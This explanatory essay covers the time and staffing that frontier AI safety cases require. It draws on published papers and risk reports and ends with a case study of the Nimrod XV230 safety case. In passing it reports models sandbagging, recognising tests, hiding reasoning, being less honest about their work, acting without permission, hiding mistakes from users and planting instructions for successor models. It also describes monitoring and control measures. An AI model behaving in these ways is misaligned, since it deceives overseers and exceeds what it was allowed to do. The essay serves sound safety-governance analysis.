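# Time and staff needed for an AI safety case, and what goes wrong when its producers are rushed

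## What a safety case is and who produces it

A safety case is a written argument that a particular system, used in a particular way, is safe enough, together with the evidence for that claim. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations write them, and regulators in those industries must approve the case before granting a licence. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the practice to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, safety had mostly meant following design rules, which critics said gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

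Researchers, governments and AI companies have since tried to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. Their definitions of a safety case differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) borrows from a British Ministry of Defence standard, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" about a given application in a given environment. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim more narrowly, as giving reasons to think that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a case that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, while AISI also wants cases for training.

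Under any of these definitions, the author has to argue for an outcome. Presenting test results or listing the good practices the developer followed does not do this unless the author also explains why they are enough.

The use of safety cases has spread, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they are effective, though most practitioners believe they are. Buhl and colleagues also cite critics who think the documents create false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review.

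### Four components and a small example

A safety case has a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Buhl and colleagues illustrate these parts with an imaginary one-trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free online account can use.

The scope specifies the system and the conditions under which the argument holds: how the developer trained the model, who has access, and which safeguards run. It also contains an expiry condition. In the example, the developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps), and for some further training, and must write a new case once the model has improved by more than that.

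The objective defines "safe enough", here as a probability below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. No test can measure a probability that small directly, so the developer needs to argue from tests people can run that the probability is below the limit.

The argument in the example is an inability argument: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer breaks this into a set of dangerous capabilities and claims that the model has none of them. Take just one, the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. To rule it out, the developer needs something like four smaller claims:

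1. A model without this ability does not push the risk above the objective.
2. In tests, the model fell short of it.
3. The testers got the best performance out of the model that it can give.
4. No improvement within the scope will carry it over the line.

Each claim needs evidence. The first might be supported by a consultation that names the experts and explains how the developer questioned them. The second needs an evaluation report with the test scripts attached, the third needs a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make a system fail), and the fourth needs a forecast from past trends.

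The third claim is the easiest to neglect, and the second means little without it. A poor score may mean that the model is weak. It may also mean that the testers spent only one afternoon on their prompts, or that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Either possibility is a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. AISI says that negative evidence, such as a red team's failure to break a safeguard, deserves trust only if there is positive reason to think the search was a good one, with capable searchers who had an incentive to succeed. Unless the producer records how much effort went into the search, readers can't tell whether a report of no findings followed two days of work or two months.

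Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient for a real model, and they expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved. This has happened in some fields. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of its safety publications, includes an overview of its GPT-6 Astra model that describes critical cybersecurity capabilities, so a safety case for Astra in that field needs a different kind of argument. Clymer and colleagues offer three: that controls would stop the model from doing harm, that the model is trustworthy, or that the developer can defer to other, credible AI systems that judge the model safe. In 2024, there were no well-established methods for gathering evidence for any of the three.

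### From producer to reviewer to decision-maker

The producer, usually a team on the developer's staff, gathers the evidence and writes the case. A reviewer who did not write the case checks it. A decision-maker then uses it to approve, delay or refuse training, internal use or release. Sometimes one body, such as a regulator, both reviews the case and makes the decision. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes a process for AISI in which either the reviewer or the decision-maker may reject the case and return it to the writer with comments.

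Buhl, Sett and colleagues advise developers to sketch the safety case's argument while they are still planning a training run, to keep records as they go, and to revise the case after release, for instance when somebody finds a new way around a safeguard.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot illustrates the first two roles. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models would take harmful actions of their own accord. Two other researchers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the report internally, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed it externally. The evidence mostly runs up to 20 August 2025, when the team completed the main draft for review (Anthropic, 2025). The team then edited the report in response to the reviews and published it on 28 October.

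METR worked from what Anthropic gave it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received drafts of the report, with and without redactions, and other material. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, it received an unredacted report and further material. A reviewer with this sort of access can catch a bad inference, but it is much harder to notice that a test is missing because nobody thought of it or had time to run it.

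Even when the reviewer does find a gap, the producer has to fill it. In May 2026 METR (2026) released two versions of its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of models automating AI research and development. The second version accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the results revealed little about the overall risk, given the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It was up to Anthropic to run a survey that fixed these problems.

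Other gaps are unknown to both the producer and the reader. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its second risk report an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use, which it had not noticed earlier. It then retroactively revised one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk. Readers of the February report could not have taken the gap into account, because Anthropic had not yet found it. Haste may not have caused the gap, but readers are equally unable to account for a check that a producer skips for lack of time and does not mention.

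A reviewer with access to the model can repeat selected tests, and a regulator can commission a third party to write a "risk case", the strongest argument that the system is dangerous, and read it beside the developer's safety case. These remedies are partial, and they take reviewers' time, which is also scarce. Buhl, Sett and colleagues note that an ethics board is more independent than an internal safety team but may have fewer hours and less hands-on knowledge of the models.

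The decision-maker is even further removed from the evidence. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) lists who fills this role: at Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer, with escalation to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in high-risk cases; at Google DeepMind, several safety and compliance councils; and at OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group that reports to the leadership. These people may not know the system intimately, so they find a written argument useful but also depend on it. If the producer ran out of time to test a claim and didn't say so in the text, the decision-maker has no easy way to find out.

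### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

AI developers issue several kinds of safety document, and it is easy to take one for another.

| Document | What it covers | Must the author argue that a system is safe enough? | Examples in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All of a developer's frontier models | No. It sets general rules for assessing and limiting severe risks | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
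| System card | One model, on publication | No. It reports tests and safeguards | Anthropic, with each model release |
| Risk report | The risk from a developer's models up to a cut-off date | In part. It may contain some or all of a safety case | Anthropic, every three to six months |
| Safety case | One system in one context of use | Yes | OpenAI, in an early form, for training runs |

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve of them. A developer with a framework still needs a safety case. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a system with "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A checklist can't settle whether safeguards are sufficient, so someone has to argue it for the model in question.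 Buhl, Sett and colleagues think the producer must also justify the framework itself, by explaining why a developer that follows it avoids unacceptable risk. OpenAI's second company-wide document, the Frontier Governance Framework (2026), explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules, but it doesn't make a safety case for any particular model.

Anthropic produces system cards with each release, risk reports every three to six months, and now more frequent standalone reports on model behaviour, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The risk report comes closest to a safety case. For the threat of misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend), Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims under a core argument, followed by a section on limitations. One claim is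 that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient, which is the sort of assumption that test results alone leave unstated.

A safety case differs from a risk report mainly in timing. A producer writes a safety case for a decision that has not yet been made, whereas a risk report comes out on a schedule and may cover models already in use, as the 2025 pilot did. The August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered that delay long by 2026 standards. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

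OpenAI has gone furthest in adopting the term "safety case". In September 2026 it said that developers should complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts), though its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case as an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that these guidelines don't cover deployment. According to AISI, Google DeepMind's framework listed a "safety case with red team validation" among its planned measures by 2024. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI wrote that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

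### The burden of proof

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the producer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise. An unfinished case therefore doesn't count as even weak or provisional approval. If the team has tested for two of five dangerous capabilities and found nothing alarming, the decision-maker has evidence about those two but still lacks a case for release.

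If a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, running short of time delays the launch. But if the model will be released unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, it launches on schedule with less testing.

Several recent texts put the burden of showing safety on the developer, at least on paper. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set limit of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not say how anyone would enforce the limits. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices under which an organisation should start or resume training, evaluation or deployment only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA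 issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. Leaders can be satisfied with weak evidence. Buhl, Sett and colleagues ask for a firmer commitment that developers will not deploy future generations of systems until a safety case has passed internal review. They also warn decision-makers against relying on early cases while the methods are still experimental, so even a finished case does not oblige anyone to approve deployment.

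A developer that accepts the burden needs to know how much time and how many people a safety case takes before a decision-maker has good reason to trust it, and what happens to the case when its producer has too little time or too few people. Buhl, Sett and colleagues identify two kinds of work: managing the risk, and recording that work and turning it into an explicit argument. They give no figure for either. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that new requirements, including safety cases, were slowing its releases.

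## The work a safety case requires and what sets its length

How long a safety case takes depends on both the effort and the elapsed time its tasks require. Effort is the amount of work, measured in person-weeks, where one person-week is one person working for one week. Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of a task to its end, however many people work on it. If a team has to run 40 evaluations that each take one person a week, the effort is 40 person-weeks, and ten people can finish in four weeks. If the team also needs a trial in which volunteers, half of them helped by the model, spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks, hiring a second trial manager won't shorten those eight weeks.

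A producer has roughly ten tasks, and extra staff help with some of them much more than with others.

| Task | People needed | What it waits for | Do more staff shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the decision and the scope | Decision-maker, safety lead, product lead | A plan for training or release | Hardly |
| Identify hazards and threat models | Specialists in each field of harm, safety engineers | The scope | Partly: fields can proceed side by side |
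| Build and validate evaluations | Evaluation engineers, specialists, often human participants | The threat models | Building, yes; human trials, no |
| Run them on the right checkpoint | Engineers with enough computing power | The checkpoint | Yes, once it exists |
| Test safeguards | Red-teamers, security engineers | Working safeguards | Partly: each retest waits for a repair |
| Write the argument | A few people who know all the evidence | A structure early on, results later | Little |
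| Search for defeaters | Challengers inside and outside the company | A draft argument | The search, yes; the resolution, often not |
| Assess confidence | Safety engineers, specialists | Resolved defeaters | Little |
| Answer the review | The staff who did the original work | The reviewer's reading | The answers, yes; the reading, no |
| Keep the case current | Monitoring and incident staff | New events | Partly |

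The guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 provide a current list of what a finished safety case should contain. OpenAI sorts them under technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the technical part covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring. The operational part includes a written dissent, approval by senior leaders, and access for auditors.

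OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because, it says, AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. In late September the company was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them within weeks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought the list was good but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

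### Scope and hazards

The first task produces a testable claim about a particular system and a particular decision. The word "deployment" is too vague to specify that decision. Buhl and colleagues use it for releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and note that it comes in many degrees. For example, a developer may publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or let customers use the model only through the company's own servers. If the weights are published, users can remove safeguards that the developer would control on its own servers.

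The decision-maker has to help set the scope of the safety case, because the producer can't guess which approval the company will want. By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. During training, OpenAI relies on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with no live internet access, while in wider use it depends more on the model's own alignment. An argument based on the sandbox therefore doesn't apply to a product that customers connect to their email. If nobody sets the scope early, the team may spend weeks on evidence for the wrong decision and only find out when somebody asks for approval.

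The second task produces a list of hazards, each with a threat model, which is an account of how the system could cause the harm. This task needs people who know the relevant fields, such as cybersecurity or biology, as well as people who know the model. Every later test depends on the list, and more testing can't make up for a hazard missing from it. For this reason, thezvi worries about what he calls the "enumeration pattern" in OpenAI's guidelines, where a developer lists the remaining risks one by one.

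Feakins and colleagues think the literature on frontier AI safety cases has skipped much of the work that established safety engineering does. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but mostly use it at the end of development, to argue that a model is safe because tests found nothing alarming. An aircraft engine, they say, is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one step in showing that it is safe.

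In the practice they describe, the producer starts a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and the action it requires. The developer first tries to eliminate the hazard. If that fails, the developer reduces the likelihood or severity of the harm and documents how. The developer also derives specific safety requirements from regulations and industry standards, most of which don't yet exist for frontier AI. Finally, a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Under the British regulatory test of "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner may stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth.

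Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model that knows about chemical and biological weapons because its training data included material on them. The data are too vast for the developer to remove every trace, so the developer trains the model on human preferences to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds another method, deliberative alignment, to catch some of what gets through. Training on human preferences can also make a model more sycophantic, and somebody has to knowingly accept that side effect.

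This takes more effort, and the work has to be done earlier and by other people. Those who choose the training data have to record their reasons at the time, because a safety team that arrives in the last month can't recover a decision nobody wrote down. Feakins and colleagues also object to a separate case for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), since the stages affect one another. It is less certain how much of this would improve a case for an AI model, because their argument rests on practice in other industries, and they expect many of those industries' quantitative methods to work poorly on systems this unpredictable. OpenAI's guidelines address part of the criticism, since they call for evidence on how the company built its training environments, but they don't cover deployment.

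### Evaluations, checkpoints and safeguards

Engineers and specialists build an evaluation by turning a threat model into tasks with a scoring rule. They validate it by checking whether the score tracks the dangerous ability. This involves checking that the tasks resemble the real ones and that the rule accepts correct answers, and measuring how well people do on the same tasks. Staff can easily divide up the task writing, but a trial with human subjects is harder to divide because the organisers have to recruit participants, obtain any ethical approval needed, and then wait while the participants work.

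Teams may be tempted to cut validation because the evaluation will produce a number without it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer hoping to show that its model is harmless may test it on an unusually hard stand-in task. The model's failure then does not show whether it could manage the easier task an attacker would set. The paper's checklist for producers also includes whether the team has allowed enough time, judged by how long similar work took elsewhere. In the paper's example, a team consults safety engineers at another company and then doubles its time estimate for validating one scoring rule.

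More people and computers save the most time in running finished evaluations, since dozens can run at once. The limit is that the version of the model the company intends to release doesn't exist until training ends. A team can use earlier checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, to practise, find broken tests and collect preliminary results, but it has to repeat the tests that matter on the final version because the earlier results describe a different model.

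A producer can't assume that a later model behaves at least as well as an earlier one. The GPT-6.1 Astra candidate was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways, according to a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by thezvi: it was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. That would produce a new checkpoint, and the behavioural tests would have to start again.

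A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track this and set thresholds for blocking a run. OpenAI also wants automated graders kept from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide that reasoning. Both measures protect the value of later evidence and must be in place before the run begins.

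Testing safeguards yields an estimate of how well they hold against deliberate attack. It takes red-teamers, security engineers and a working version of the safeguards. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the red team attacks the sandbox with checkpoints from the frontier run itself, after a separate safety analysis of whether it may use them. The team also attacks every service the model could touch during training, such as a stored copy of the internet. A larger team will find holes sooner, but somebody must then repair each hole and test the repair, which may open another. The finishing date therefore depends more on the number of rounds than on the number of attackers. If the producer concedes that the model is dangerous but relies on controls, skipping this task leaves the safety case with no evidence that those controls work.

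Monitoring needs staff as well as software. 卜 reports that OpenAI wants monitors that catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, with a deadline for answering each priority alert. If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. A company with too few people on call would therefore have its training interrupted, which is better than having it continue with alerts unread.

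### The argument and its defeaters

The written argument shows the decision-maker how the results support the claim. A few people can start on its structure before any results come in, and an early draft exposes missing evidence while there is still time to gather it. Adding writers helps little, because someone has to keep the whole argument in mind to notice inconsistencies, such as "uplift" having a stricter meaning in the main claim than in the evidence supporting it.

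Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation Arcadia Impact worked through this and the next two tasks using Assurance 2.0, a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. The producer first builds a positive case, in which evidence supports the top claim through logically valid steps. Then the producer and others build a negative case by searching for defeaters and trying to resolve them. Finally, somebody assesses the remaining doubts and decides whether they are acceptable. The aim is a justification challenged so thoroughly that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision.

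They applied the method to a published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues fault that template for supporting one claim, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, directly with evidence and no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part of it. In their hypothetical version, the developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this:

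- monitoring detects the attack within one day;
- staff update the safety case within five days;
- the company takes the model offline within one day after that.

These add up to seven days only if nobody waits between the steps. The method requires the producer to write that assumption down as a "side-claim" so that a reviewer can challenge it. Each of the three smaller claims also needs evidence and a side-claim that the evidence is relevant. For example, a successful shutdown drill supports the third claim only if the drill resembled a real emergency.

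Defeaters can arise at any of these points. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion doesn't follow even if the evidence is good. In the example, one defeater is that attackers have used novel methods for weeks before anyone noticed, which casts doubt on the one-day limit on detection. Another is that decision-makers have ignored shutdown protocols under pressure to keep a system online, a problem that a drill will reveal only if it includes that pressure.

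Barrett and colleagues don't expect the people who write a safety case to find all its defeaters, because the writers want it to succeed. They recommend that a team with varied backgrounds attack its own draft in regular sessions, then have it challenged by people elsewhere in the company who had no part in it, and then by outsiders. The team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch, partly because the reviewers didn't strongly expect the system to be safe.

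OpenAI's written dissent is a version of the second round. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the team responsible for the training run must reply. The dissenter needs enough time to understand the run and enough standing to challenge the people running it. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of a more ambitious approach, the separate risk case. They note that industry authorities, including the British Ministry of Defence, considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

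Several people can search for defeaters at once, but resolving them often has to happen in sequence. If a defeater turns out to be correct, the developer must change the system or the argument, and the change may invalidate analysis already done. Barrett and colleagues therefore advise teams to begin with defeaters that threaten the logic of the case, and then take those that would force the widest changes. They rank the rest with a score:

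(probability that the defeater is correct + gain in confidence if it is refuted) ÷ effort to resolve it

Teams can weight each term. With equal weights and invented values, the defeater about undetected attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or about 1.38, and the one about ignored shutdown protocols scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8, or 0.85, so the team would start with undetected attacks. This order makes sense if the team eventually gets through the list. If a deadline cuts the work short, the remaining defeaters will tend to be those that take the most effort to resolve, and they may be no less serious than the ones the team resolved.

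### How much confidence is enough

Assessing confidence yields a judgment of how far the decision-maker should believe the top claim. Assurance 2.0 allows the producer to express this as a probability. In the seven-day example there are seven components: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that nobody waits between steps. If the seven are independent and the top claim needs all of them, confidence in it is their product:

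P(top claim) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

A more cautious method adds up the doubt in each component (1 minus its probability) and subtracts the total from 1. This gives a lower limit that holds even if the components are related.

Barrett and colleagues first tried values that might seem reasonable. They gave the evidence probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and the side-claims values between 0.7 and 0.9. Multiplying these gave a confidence of 0.17. The cautious method, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1, gave zero because the doubts came to 1.5. They then asked how high seven equal values would have to be for an overall confidence of 95 per cent. Multiplication (p⁷ = 0.95) requires 0.9927 and the cautious method (7p − 6 = 0.95) requires 0.9929, so each component needs a confidence of about 99.3 per cent. These seven components are only part of one case about one kind of harm, and 95 per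 cent may be too low for a catastrophic harm.

Much of the work in a safety case comes from gathering different kinds of evidence for the same claim. A producer with 80 per cent confidence in a component can't reach 99 per cent by assigning more staff to repeat the same test. Under the formula that Barrett and colleagues take from Bloomfield and Rushby, a second piece of evidence adds most when, given the first, it would be surprising if the claim were false but not if it were true. Evidence from a different source meets that condition better than more evidence from the same source. To show that it would detect new attacks, a developer might combine automated analysis of criminal chat groups with intelligence from other companies' security centres, provided that each catches attacks the other misses. The second method needs its own specialists and its own validation.

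The arithmetic assumes that every component is necessary, but a producer can sometimes support one claim with several separate arguments, so the claim may stand even if one of them fails. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves give the absolute figures little significance and prefer to use them to compare versions of an argument. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Every added claim that carries any doubt also lowers the result, so a thorough case tends to score worse than a thin one, and a hurried producer could raise the score by leaving claims out.

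A producer with a good number still can't skip the earlier stages. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it attacks, and every claim above it, unsupported. The producer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument to address it, or have somebody accept it as a residual doubt. Accepting it also takes work, because somebody has to assess how severe and how likely the harm is. That assessment becomes circular for novel attacks. The developer monitors for them because nobody can foresee them, and then has to estimate the risk that monitoring will miss an attack nobody can foresee.

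Barrett and colleagues tried to make one part of the work faster and more repeatable. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts gives estimates, sees the group's answers, and then estimates again. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each assigned an expert role, and ran up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's forecasts were better calibrated than the human forecasts used for comparison. They then gave the panel eight defeaters from the cyber template. The panel rated seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent likely to be correct, including 66 per cent for the concern that evaluators under pressure may bias their tasks.

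The estimates varied little across repeated runs, but 50 copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Even a perfect forecast would only identify which defeaters to worry about, and someone would still have to resolve them.

Other industries have standards that set how much assurance each level of risk requires, such as ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers decide for themselves when to stop work on a safety case. Without an agreed stopping point, they can easily stop just because the launch date has arrived.

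### Review, approval and upkeep

A review takes up the producer's staff time as well as adding a wait. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says their access can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as well as discussions with the researchers and engineers who did the work, the people a rushed project can least spare. One assessor, Apollo Research, planned to have six people spend four months testing claims about, for example, whether training gave the model any incentive to subvert its developer.

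Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Each attestation Apollo needs means another request that somebody at OpenAI has to answer. Extra staff at the developer can answer these requests sooner, but they can't read the case for the reviewer. If several reviewers divide the case among them, at least one should still read all of it, since some faults show only when sections are read together. Official reviewers may also be hard to find. At a workshop that Barrett and colleagues cite, British regulators said they were short of technical experts.

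Approvers also need time to read the safety case. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review it, and each can veto the run. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and some technical staff, so that people at one level of management don't hold them all. Decision-makers without a technical background need help to use the document. Barrett and colleagues suggest a diagram showing ratings of the evidence, the argument, agreement among reviewers and overall confidence. They would add a signed statement in which the evaluator explains, among other things, which doubts they explored and what evidence could have proved them wrong. Preparing the diagram and statement takes little effort compared with the tests.

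After approval, the producer has to keep the safety case valid. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security hole, OpenAI's guidelines call for immediately starting to plan a pause of all affected training. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause. They may retrain the model with one component of the training removed, or rerun it from the same point to see how often it repeats the behaviour. Both need computing power and people who know the original run. OpenAI also wants regular internal progress reports during the investigation and public findings when it ends.

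The amount of this work depends on what counts as an incident. thezvi would include any attempt at misbehaviour, even one that a safeguard prevented or the model abandoned. This would give the developer earlier warnings but also more investigations to staff. OpenAI began its disclosures on 16 September 2026 with six reports, including some on models that had hidden mistakes from users and inserted instructions for their successors. The earliest case dated from October 2025, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The company cautioned that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. A producer who wants to cite a rate in a safety case has to measure it separately.

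The people who keep a safety case up to date are often the same people needed to write the next one. In the seven-day example from Barrett and colleagues, the whole claim depends on staff being able to revise the safety case within five days of a new attack. They point out that monitoring, revision and shutdown may share one budget and one team. If an attack comes when that team is too busy with the next model's launch to meet the five-day limit, the argument for the model already in use fails.

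## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case finished in a hurry

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 service personnel on board died. The producers of the aircraft's safety case had finished it about 18 months earlier.

The British government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for his aviation work, to examine how the Ministry of Defence had come to judge the aircraft safe. He and his team studied many thousands of documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that a careful and competent safety case would have prevented the loss. His executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes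 rushed work and cut corners. He also found complacency, poor checking and concealment, which could have ruined the safety case even without time pressure.

### The fault in the aircraft

The fire needed fuel and something to ignite it. Haddon-Cave thought it most likely that fuel overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment that was meant to stay dry, and met a hot air duct. Three design changes over twenty years had made this possible:

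- In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the "cross-feed" duct, which carried hot air.
- In about 1979 British Aerospace added a duct for a supplementary conditioning pack (SCP), which helped to cool the aircraft's equipment.
- In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight.

British Aerospace later became part of BAE Systems, which the ministry hired to look for hazards in the aircraft. BAE Systems therefore had good access to knowledge of the design, but it was also judging its predecessor's work.

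### Schedule, money and staff

The safety case had three phases. BAE Systems carried out the first two, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In the terms used above for AI safety cases, BAE Systems was the first producer and QinetiQ was the reviewer. The project team was the customer, then the second producer, and then the decision-maker, so it approved a document it had partly written.

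| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2001 | Work on the safety case begins |
| September 2002 | New regulations make safety cases compulsory for military aircraft |
| August 2004 | BAE Systems and the project team meet to categorise the hazards |
| November 2004 | The SCP duct ruptures on another Nimrod, XV227 |
| March 2005 | The safety case is complete |
| September 2006 | XV230 catches fire |

Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the Review as saying that the whole exercise took nearly four years and cost a little over £400,000. That averages about £2,000 a week, which would pay for very few engineers at any one time, so the effort that went into the case may have been small despite the long elapsed time.

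Haddon-Cave called the first two phases rushed, poorly planned and poorly managed. He held three BAE Systems managers primarily responsible for the company's failures: the chief airworthiness engineer, the task leader, and the manager for flight systems and avionics. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the task, with too little supervision. It also didn't involve the aircraft's operators enough in BAE Systems' work or follow its own safety management plan.

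By the handover in 2004, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning someone still had to deal with them, and 30 per cent "Unclassified", meaning nobody had assigned them a risk level. Some hazards, including the most important one, were in both groups, so between 40 and 70 per cent of the list was unfinished. For many of these hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

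### From the hazard list to the signatures

The danger from the hot ducts was already listed as Hazard H73, one of the hazards that BAE Systems left open and unclassified. Extra time may not help a team find a hazard that nobody has imagined, but this one had been identified and lacked a proper assessment.

More time would probably have helped most at this step, if the right people had used it. To assess H73, someone had to ask whether fuel could reach the duct and whether the duct was hot enough to ignite it. An engineer could answer the second question from technical data. Talking to people who refuelled the aircraft in flight would have helped with the first, but BAE Systems had too little contact with them.

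The second chance came at the handover meetings. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. QinetiQ's representative was inadequately briefed and asked no intelligent questions. If someone at the meeting had asked how many entries were unfinished, counting them would have taken very little time.

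The project team then had to decide how serious the outstanding risks were, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave considered this plainly wrong. The team leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the team had missed a chance to identify the risk because of a mistake in the hazard assessment, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. He said they would not have passed the aircraft as safe to fly if they had known what they knew by the time of the inquest.

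Some of that knowledge was available earlier. The duct rupture on XV227 happened in November 2004, three months after the August meeting and about four months before the safety case was complete. Haddon-Cave said it should have been a "wake up call". Even if the project team had categorised H73 by then, it had time to reopen the entry. A senior engineer who knew about both the rupture and the hazard list might have connected them, but extra months would have been less useful to a junior manager with little supervision.

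The sign-off was the last chance to catch the unfinished work. QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the company's reports, and the project team had not read them carefully. Anyone who had read the reports would have found open hazards in work that was supposed to be finished. Reading them would have taken far less time than the assessments BAE Systems had left undone.

### How much of the failure was due to haste

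Haddon-Cave thought a "general malaise" had fatally undermined the whole process. The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as a documentary exercise when it should have been an analytical one.

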